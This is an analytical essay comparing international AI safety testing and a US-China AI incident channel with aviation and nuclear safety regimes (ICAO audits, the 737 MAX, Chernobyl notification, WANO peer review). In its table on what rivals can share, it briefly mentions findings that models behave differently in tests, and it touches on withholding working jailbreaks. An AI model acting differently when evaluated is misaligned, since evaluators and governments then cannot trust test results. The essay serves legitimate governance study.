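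Access to models is a harder problem than equipment. The three models the Network named were all open-weight, so the institutes needed no company's permission to test them. Testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. The American and British institutes have relied mainly on voluntary agreements. Under these, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to require access to general-purpose models for evaluation. None of these arrangements automatically gives the other members of the Network access.

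Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator who can test a model for only a week, with no say over which version, learns much less than one who can return with new questions.

### A network without China or duties

China's absence is the Network's largest gap. A group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it does not take part in the joint tests. Members can still test Chinese open-weight models without China's help. The American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and reported that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. The Chinese government could easily read such a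 report as advertising for American companies, and would find jointly designed tests harder to dismiss.

Members do not have to act on a result, because a network creates no legal duties. If all ten institutes found that a model helped novices make a pathogen, each government would decide for itself whether to act.

Priorities also change with governments. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. That June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a month later the Network published an exercise in which the United States had not taken part. The timing suggests, but does not prove, a connection between the reorganization and the absence. The United States stayed in the Network, and its standards agency, NIST, announced the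 2026 points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The best-practice document also draws heavily on American guidance.

Supporters can present this as an advantage of loose arrangements, since the United States could miss one exercise and return without leaving or rejoining anything. The Network also completed three exercises in about nine months, less time than many governments take to ratify a treaty. It kept costs down by using public benchmarks, free software and models that anyone could download.

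Trust between the technical teams is harder to measure, but the mathematics test provides some evidence. Singapore's institute let foreign colleagues examine its code and then published both its original score and the corrected one. The teams also learned from one exercise to the next. In the second, markers could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them, so in the third the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. Such trust could make a testing rule easier to agree on, but is much less certain to make governments want one.

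### What rivals can safely share

The Network's members are mostly governments on friendly terms with one another. Sharing safety science with a rival is riskier, and the risk depends on what is shared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers how far joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side opportunities to do harm. It concludes that ways of verifying agreements and shared protocols for safety work may be suitable areas for cooperation.

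The reasoning is clearest for verification. A government will not trust a monitoring device that only its rival understands, so the device is useful only if both sides know how it works. That knowledge does little to help either side build a more powerful model. It still carries some risk, because engineers who study how to monitor a data centre may learn how to break into one.

A broader group reached a similar view in the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, published in May 2025. The consensus came out of a meeting of over 100 people from universities, industry and government, according to Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise*, and its authors included American and Chinese researchers. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They argued that rivals have reason to share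 some of this work, such as verification methods and risk management standards, because it serves a common interest and gives little competitive advantage.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, proposes openness by default, with fuller details for trusted bodies and the model's developer. It says evaluators should withhold working jailbreak methods and test questions that contain dangerous knowledge. They should also keep many ordinary test questions private, because developers may otherwise train their models on the answers. The table applies this approach to rivals.

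| What one side might share | What a rival could gain from it | Who could reasonably see it |
|---|---|---|
| How to report a test, including settings and number of runs | Very little | Everyone |
| A method of verifying an agreement | Perhaps some knowledge of how to attack data centres or chips | Both rivals, after a security review |
| A finding that models behave differently in tests | A warning about its own models | Everyone |
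| Techniques for getting the best performance from a model | More capable products | General advice for everyone; the best techniques for close partners |
| Questions about making weapons | Dangerous knowledge, or a chance to train on the answers | A few vetted testers |
| A working jailbreak | A way to misuse the model | The developer and trusted institutes |

Some evidence is both useful to governments and commercially sensitive. For example, an outside evaluator given access to a developer's internal data might find that AI is speeding up the company's own research. Governments would have good reason to want the details, because faster progress leaves them less time to test models and write rules. But the same data might show a competitor which methods to copy, so the company could plausibly insist that the evaluator publish the conclusion and leave out most of the evidence.

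The company would also have a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy was necessary. They could read the evaluator's conclusion but could not review the work behind it, whereas the three institutes reviewed one another's work in the mathematics test.

Among allies, a national institute could read the full evidence in confidence and tell the other institutes whether it supports the conclusion. This would be much less useful between the United States and China. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American institute's assurance about an American company, and the company and the US government would be most reluctant to share the evidence that might convince those officials.

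## Aviation: common standards, audits and accident investigation

Chinese officials accept an American certificate that an American airliner landing in Beijing is fit to fly, and American officials do the same for Chinese airliners landing in Los Angeles. Both countries belong to a treaty system that sets minimum standards for these certificates and also audits the regulators that issue them. The two governments would not trust each other so easily about an AI model, but some researchers want governments to accept one another's assurances about AI developers on similar terms.

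### Standards a state may decline

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, in about a month in late 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The convention covers only civil aircraft, not military, customs or police flights.

Each state keeps full control of its own airspace, and under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention a foreign airline needs the state's permission to run a scheduled service there. Most of the pressure to meet the common standards comes from the state's power to refuse that permission.

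Article 37 gives ICAO the job of adopting international standards on matters such as airworthiness, crew licences and accident investigation. ICAO's Council, a smaller group of states elected by the full membership, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states object, so no parliament has to ratify it. It still typically takes about two years for a standard to go from first technical review to application.

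The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (UK Foreign Office, 1953) allows a state to depart from an ICAO standard, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has just amended the standard. ICAO then informs every other state. Article 33 gives states a reason to comply, because other states are obliged to recognise their aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft that fails an airworthiness standard must carry a list of its shortcomings and needs permission from each state it enters.

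An AI treaty could borrow this arrangement. A government that did not want to require outside testing before release would have to say so, and other governments could then decide whether to admit its developers' models. Governments might accept this more readily than majority voting, because no standard would bind a state that had openly declined it.

### What the audits measure

For its first half-century, ICAO mostly relied on states to report their own compliance. In 1999 it launched a universal audit programme. The auditors examine a country's regulator, not its airlines. They ask, among other things, whether the country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working licensing system. The questions cover eight areas, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions the auditors mark satisfactory, as the law firm Deneys explains.

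In 2023 the auditors marked Nigeria unsatisfactory on 53 questions about its oversight of aerodromes. The published percentages imply that 124 questions applied, so Nigeria was satisfactory on 71, or 57.3%. After a follow-up visit in April 2026, it was satisfactory on 118, for a preliminary score of 95.2%. African Pilot (2026) reported that Nigeria's score across all areas had risen from 70.23% to 91.45%, against a world average of 70.4%.

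ICAO had audited 187 states by the end of 2024. After 80 years of common standards, states satisfied an average of 67.71% of the audit questions (ICAO, 2025). The weakest area was accident investigation, at 56.05%.

The score gives every question the same weight, so a country could do well overall and still have a dangerous gap. ICAO therefore announces the worst failings separately as "significant safety concerns". At the end of 2024 nine of these remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

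Scores also go out of date. In audits from 2022 to 2024, 25 results rose, by about 11 points on average, and 17 fell, by about 17 points. Some countries had evidently kept a good score long after their oversight had weakened. ICAO carried out only 20 audit activities in 2025, and states postponed seven, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). In the same newsletter, the programme's head said ICAO needed to explore time limits on old results.

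ICAO audited China and the United States in 2024, and both countries lend it staff for the programme. This matters a good deal for AI because neither country has ever accepted full IAEA safeguards on its nuclear activities. They accept aviation audits partly because the auditors examine how a regulator does its job, which reveals few commercial or military secrets.

### Who can keep an airline out

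ICAO has no power to ground an airline over a bad audit. The Chicago Convention provides penalties for an airline or state that defies a ruling in a formal dispute, but for everyday safety ICAO depends on governments that control access to large markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and it can restrict or prohibit flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fail. In practice, a failing grade mainly stops those airlines from adding services to the United States. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum.

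The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The list can cover a single airline or every airline under a particular regulator. In 2007 the EU banned all of Indonesia's airlines, and it cleared the last of them in 2018.

Thailand's case shows how an audit can lead to pressure from other countries. ICAO's auditors found serious problems there in early 2015. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines apply for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

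Russia has been much harder to influence. In 2022, when sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back their aircraft, Russia put hundreds of them on its own register, although the Chicago Convention forbids registration in two countries at once. ICAO raised a safety concern. But European and American governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines as a sanction, so they had little left to threaten Russia with.

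### Investigating accidents to prevent the next one

Article 26 of the convention makes the state where an accident happens responsible for an inquiry, and lets the state where the aircraft is registered send observers. Annex 13, which ICAO first adopted in 1951, also lets the states of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer send representatives. Under the annex, investigators should publish or circulate preliminary findings within 30 days and, if they can, a final report within a year. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation from them has 90 days to explain what they will do about it.

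Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, since pilots and engineers who expect their words to reach a prosecutor have reason to say less. Courts can still punish people, but only in separate proceedings.

Many investigations fall short of this. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, has complained that delayed investigations hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the investigation was still going on more than a year later.

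Regulators also want to hear about mistakes that do not end in a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn TWA's.

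The United States responded with a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. If someone reports an unintentional violation promptly, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Airlines now also pool data from flight recorders, so analysts can spot a risky approach that seemed unremarkable to each crew. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins of the University of North Dakota gives data sharing and cooperation much of the credit for safe flying.

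Collecting safety data helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. The FAA had these records before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

### How much safer, and because of whom

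Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of nearly 40 between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022. Airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in the first period and one for every 13.7 million in the second.

Recent years have been less steady. The table gives ICAO's figures for scheduled commercial flights, including figures from ICAO (2025) and Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

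| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 1.87 | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths | 72 | 296 | 387 |

Fatal accidents are now so rare that one crash can determine whether a year's safety record looks good or bad. The Air India crash caused two-thirds of the deaths in 2025. The statistics also depend on definitions. IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice as many as ICAO, but reported a lower overall accident rate of 1.32 per million flights.

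To argue for its own contribution, ICAO projected how many fatal accidents there would have been after 1999 if the ratio of fatal accidents to traffic had stayed at its 1975–1999 low. The projection rose with traffic, while the actual number fell. This is weak evidence for the audits, because flying was already getting safer before they began. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk fell nearly fourfold between 1968–1977 and 1988–1997, then about sixfold over the next two decades. The audits may have helped, but so may many other changes in those years.

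Flying became safer partly because engines became more reliable and airlines installed equipment that warns pilots about high ground and nearby aircraft. ICAO standards helped spread this equipment around the world, usually after engineers had developed it and national regulators had required it. Trager and colleagues, who want to copy ICAO, concede that much of the safety gain does not come directly from it, and credit national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together. The most defensible claim for ICAO is that it brought weaker regulators closer to the practice of stronger ones, which improves safety only if the stronger regulators' practice is sound.

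### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing had increased the distance the software could move the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

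Regulators elsewhere relied heavily on the American approval. Article 33 covers certificates for individual aircraft, and agreements between regulators apply the same principle to new designs, so each authority can concentrate on a few points instead of repeating the whole examination. As a result, European, Chinese and other regulators admitted the MAX without finding the flaw.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings within a month. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed another 157 people.

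China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. European regulators later insisted on their own review of the redesign and cleared the MAX two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

A good audit score would not have prevented any of this, because ICAO's auditors check whether a country has a competent system for approving aircraft and do not re-examine particular designs. The United States had one of the most respected systems in the world. The same weakness is more serious for frontier AI, because people in most countries use the same few models. If every government had to accept the judgement of the developer's home regulator, a danger that regulator missed would reach every country at once. The three institutes that got different scores from the same model found their errors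 only because each had run the test.

The groundings also showed that restricting market access can put pressure on a powerful state. China and the EU could keep an American product out without the FAA's agreement, and the FAA gave way within two days. But they used that power only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in 2023, modelled partly on ICAO. It would work with regulators and companies to set minimum standards for civilian AI. It would then certify countries, not companies or models, after checking that each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

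They suggested, for example, that every certified country should license frontier models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Data centre operators would have to refuse unlicensed projects and report training runs. A country without the staff to supervise its companies could ask the organisation to do the technical monitoring, but would still impose any penalties itself.

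Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They could ban imports of products that had uncertified countries' AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change the rules or risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues warned that this arrangement could become a weakness if a major market left, because other countries might follow.

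The proposal would also protect secrets better than international inspection. American officials would inspect American developers and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, so the organisation's staff would see much less of either side's technology. Trager and colleagues admit that writing some standards would require knowledge of the latest methods. They suggest that a government might recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but expect such a recommendation to persuade fewer people.

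*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) adds a lighter option based on industry safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power. AI companies could start such bodies without waiting for a treaty. IATA, for example, runs a scheme in which outside auditors examine an airline's safety practices and other airlines can use the results. Airlines must pass the audit to be IATA members.

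### Whether AI meets the conditions

Aviation regulators could learn from accidents because crashes were numerous and impossible to overlook. AI failures are common too, but a company may be alone in knowing about a failure inside its own systems, and harm from bad advice or a subtle software error may never be traced to a model. The worst dangers, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a severe loss of control, would have to be prevented the first time.

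Supporters can answer that aviation also learns from near misses, and that AI systems can keep records at least as detailed as a flight recorder's. This is a good answer for failures that give some warning, but the anonymity that makes people willing to report is harder to copy. Hundreds of airlines fly similar aircraft, so a report with the names removed could have come from almost any of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so competitors could often guess whose model had failed.

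Engineering is a bigger difference. Aircraft designers can measure how often parts fail and combine the results, and regulators expect them to show that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* acknowledges that AI risk management is young but argues that it can borrow from older industries. Supporters can add that aviation was far from mature in 1944, before passenger jets existed, and that its standards developed along with the aircraft.

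That history is encouraging about starting early, but aviation standards had decades to develop. Ho and colleagues doubted that an AI standards body could keep up with the technology. In their 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a compute threshold and said that it would need adjusting. A year later, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) described 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, as the emerging standard. At ICAO's usual pace of two years per standard, the first figure would have been obsolete before it applied. Trager and colleagues would give the work to a private or public-private body that could revise its standards faster than a UN agency. That might be fast enough, but governments may be less willing to restrict trade on a private body's judgment.

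Airlines also had a strong commercial need for common rules, because they could hardly operate international flights if every country demanded different equipment and licences. AI developers would prefer a single set of tests, but they can do business without one. A company can offer a model over the internet from another continent, and anyone can copy an open-weight model after its release.

The import ban is the weakest part of the scheme, because a customs officer can turn back an aircraft but could not tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to write the software in a washing machine. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Export controls on chips look more practical, since chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Belfield also makes access to chips the main reward for joining the agency he proposes.

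However, the reward works only if countries believe they will receive it. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for a country to receive advanced chips, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. The United States already limits chip exports to China to hold back a rival. Chinese leaders would have little reason to submit to certification if the restrictions might stay in place afterwards, much as Russian airlines had little to gain from satisfying ICAO while sanctions kept them out. The scheme could still work for the many countries that want chips and have no such rivalry with the United States.

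Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests also diverge more in AI than in aviation. A government may well gain when a rival delays its best model, whereas it gains nothing from the crash of a rival's airliner. They suggest starting with a small group of like-minded countries, which could agree faster and trust each other's judgements. But if the group left out China, or failed to win over the United States, much of frontier development would remain outside the rules.

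*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the aviation and shipping systems but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions. Governments could still copy individual parts of the aviation system, and accident investigation may be the best place to start. After the Hugging Face breach, no treaty gave investigators from other countries a right to join an inquiry or receive its findings, and experts disagreed publicly about the cause. An AI version of Annex 13 could require the country where the harm occurred to investigate, let the developer's government take part, and make the developer preserve its records. This would not require trade bans or agreement between the United States and China on how dangerous AI is.

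## Nuclear safety: peer review, incident reporting, and alert channels for AI

ICAO's standards rest on a treaty that almost every state has joined. The radiation limit for nuclear workers is nearly as widespread, although it comes from a private committee of scientists whose advice is not binding. Governments added treaties on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but these proved weaker than their legal form suggests.

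### The dose limit

In 1928 a congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up what is now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), because X-rays and radium were injuring and killing the people who worked with them. The ICRP is a charity and chooses its own members. A separate UN committee of scientists reviews research on what radiation does to the body, and the ICRP uses that evidence to recommend limits on exposure.

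The table gives the main ones in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose that accounts for how harmful each kind of radiation is. Natural sources give most people two or three mSv a year. The figures for 1934 and 1950 are approximate because the ICRP used older units then.

| Year | Limit for workers, per year | Limit for the public, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 500 mSv | None |
| 1950 | 150 mSv | None |
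| 1958 | 50 mSv on average | 5 mSv |
| 1990 | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and never more than 50 | 1 mSv |

By 1990 scientists had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki long enough to see many more cancers, and physicists had recalculated the survivors' doses. The ICRP raised its estimate of a worker's risk of fatal cancer from 1.25% to 4% per 1,000 mSv. A person who received 50 mSv a year for 47 working years would accumulate 2,350 mSv and have a risk of about 9% of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. At 20 mSv a year the risk is just under 4%, which the ICRP judged about the most a worker should have to accept.

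The IAEA and five other international organisations wrote the new limits into their Basic Safety Standards, which the IAEA published in 1996. A European directive of the same year required EU members to apply the limits by May 2000. Britain went slightly further and set a flat 20 mSv a year for most workers. China put the averaged limit into a national standard in 2002. None of these governments had to follow the ICRP, but a ministry without its own radiation biologists could adopt a number that its counterparts abroad already used.

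The United States adopted the 1 mSv limit for the public but kept 50 mSv for workers. Its nuclear regulator decided in 2012 not to lower the workers' limit, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the assumption, central to the ICRP's method, that every extra dose adds some risk. The American exception has done little damage to the system. Setting dose limits is close to a pure coordination problem, because a country with a looser limit mainly endangers its own workers, most of whom receive far less than even a stricter limit would allow, and it gains no lead over a rival.

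The ICRP has critics on both sides. In 2005, the French academies of science and medicine argued that its method overstates the risk of very small doses of radiation. Others have complained for decades that the ICRP, which picks its own members, is too close to the professions it advises.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the sievert, the unit of radiation dose. A worker's badge measures exposure to the radiation that causes harm, whereas training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. The history of radiation limits is more encouraging for anyone who has to set a threshold before the science is ready. The ICRP's first limit was about 25 times the present one, and governments kept tightening it without restarting negotiations each time. But people fell ill under the early limits, and a badly chosen AI threshold might allow harm on a larger scale.

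### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, detectors at Sweden's Forsmark power station, about 1,100 km away, found fallout on a worker's shoes. The Soviet government admitted the accident on television that evening.

Governments then acted quickly. Experts in Vienna drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in under four weeks that summer. The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. The Soviet Union, China and the United States had all joined within about two years. It probably helped that governments only had to agree to share information.

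The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another country's radiation safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. The first message covers what happened, when and where. The state then sends more information as it obtains it, including the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. Every party also names a contact point available day and night.

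The convention does not define "forthwith" in hours, and it sets no penalty for failing to report. The state that has the accident decides whether the release could matter abroad. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would do it.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant stands. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no government has accepted responsibility. The levels were too low to endanger anyone in Europe, so Russia could have argued that it had nothing to report even if the material came from Mayak.

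Most failures at nuclear plants have no effects across borders. National authorities report these events and their causes to one another through a confidential system run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. In the early 2010s the system received roughly 80 reports a year, when the world had more than 430 reactors, so it can have covered only some of the events operators could have learned from. A public scale rates the severity of events from 0 to 7, with each step about ten times as serious as the one before. The IAEA asks countries to report anything at level 2 or above within a day. A similar scale would be useful for AI because officials could debate what belongs at each level before an emergency, rather than having to decide during one what counts as "serious".

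### Operators who review each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American electricity companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends its staff, with engineers on loan from other companies, to examine every American plant. After Chernobyl, operators from around the world met in Moscow in 1989 and founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members include almost every company that runs a commercial power reactor, including those in Russia, China and the United States.

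A WANO peer review takes two or three weeks. About twenty people, most of them engineers and managers from other plants, watch control-room crews and maintenance teams at work, read records and interview staff. They compare what they find with WANO's written standards and tell the plant's managers where it falls short. WANO gives the results to the company's chief executive but does not publish them. A smaller team returns later to see what has changed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO went from reviewing each plant about every six years to every four.

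Secrecy encourages frankness, as it does in aviation's confidential reporting, but outsiders have to take WANO's word that the reviews are tough.

### The 1994 convention and the amendment that failed

The Convention on Nuclear Safety made peer review between governments a treaty obligation. Its duties are flexible, like those in the Council of Europe's AI convention. If a plant is unsafe, the government must ensure that the operator urgently makes all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If the plant cannot be upgraded, the government should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic consequences when choosing the date. Parties that disagree about the convention's meaning consult one another at a review meeting. The debates there are confidential, and no court or inspector can overrule a government.

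After Fukushima, in December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a firmer standard to the convention. Parties would have to design and build plants so that an accident would not leave land outside the site contaminated for years. The same objective would apply to existing plants, where operators would use it to identify and make improvements. At the review meeting in April 2014, enough parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference.

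The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and would leave some parties bound by the old text and others by the new one. Three-quarters of the parties did need to ratify an amendment, which would then bind only those that had ratified it. The United States also had about a hundred reactors, most of them designed decades earlier, and some would have been expensive to improve.

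The diplomatic conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and dropped the amendment the same day. The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. It contains much of the Swiss objective for new plants, but its provisions for existing plants are periodic safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration is not binding, but the parties agreed to report on how they were applying it, so their peers could question them about it.

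When the rule became expensive for important members, they softened it, a pattern Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would recognise. The declaration did apply to every party immediately, whereas an amendment might still have been awaiting ratifications ten years later. The European Union managed to bind its members without that delay. It had adopted a directive with a similar objective in July 2014, which a court can enforce against them.

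### Does peer review make reactors safer?

Operators' own figures suggest that plants became safer. WANO reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a plant's protection system reacts to something abnormal, fell from about 1.8 per 7,000 hours of operation in 1990 to about 0.6 two decades later. Equipment, training and national regulation also improved over those years. Since almost every commercial reactor takes part in peer reviews, researchers have no unreviewed group for comparison.

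The IAEA sends teams to review nuclear plants when governments invite them. On follow-up visits, it finds that plants have resolved or made good progress on well over 90% of the problems the teams raised. This shows that operators act on the reviews, but it is weaker evidence that the reviews prevent accidents, partly because governments choose which plants to offer for review.

The most detailed study is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO. One of his cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers dismissed INPO's criticism for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded that the industry's self-policing worked because a regulator with the power to close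 plants backed it, and because every company believed that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

Fukushima is the strongest evidence against nuclear peer review. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres was possible at the site, where the defences were designed for 5.7 metres. It had not raised them when the tsunami struck in March 2011. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how staff ran the plant, not on whether it was designed for a large enough tsunami. An IAEA team that examined Japan's regulators in 2007 asked them to clarify who was responsible for what, but described the legal framework as comprehensive. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulators had been far too close to the industry.

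Peer review probably makes daily operation more careful, but it is much less reliable against a rare danger that the reviewers did not set out to examine. That is a serious weakness for frontier AI, and competition between developers would be another problem. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same buyers. A review team drawn from rival developers could still look at incident procedures or the security of test environments, where good practice is less of a commercial secret than training methods.

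### What Washington and Beijing agreed

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of how it was staffed.

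Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place that September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Trade negotiations are an unusual setting for AI safety, but they give two senior officials a regular occasion to discuss it.

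China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets out the agreement in three sentences. The two sides agree to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in November 2026, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is almost the same, but it uses "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term for AI, and puts the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

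Neither government's text defines an incident or gives a response time. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have settled some of this in private, but if so, companies and other countries do not know what to expect.

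Bessent gave a few more details on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

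It is unclear whether the November session took place. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cover chips, tariffs and the military understanding, but do not mention a working session or the incident channel. A conversation between presidents might count as the promised exchange, but it is a poor substitute for engineers agreeing on a reporting form. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

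| | 1986 nuclear convention | US-China incident channel, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Political understanding |
| Trigger | A release that could matter for another country's radiation safety | An "AI incident" or "SI incident", undefined |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None |
| Who answers | A named contact point, day and night | Not stated |
| Content of a warning | A list in the treaty | Not stated |
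| Who receives it | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI channel, since governments wrote the convention just after Chernobyl, and the September texts are announcements rather than operating rules. Still, the convention's drafters needed only a few weeks to settle most of the questions whose rows are blank for AI.

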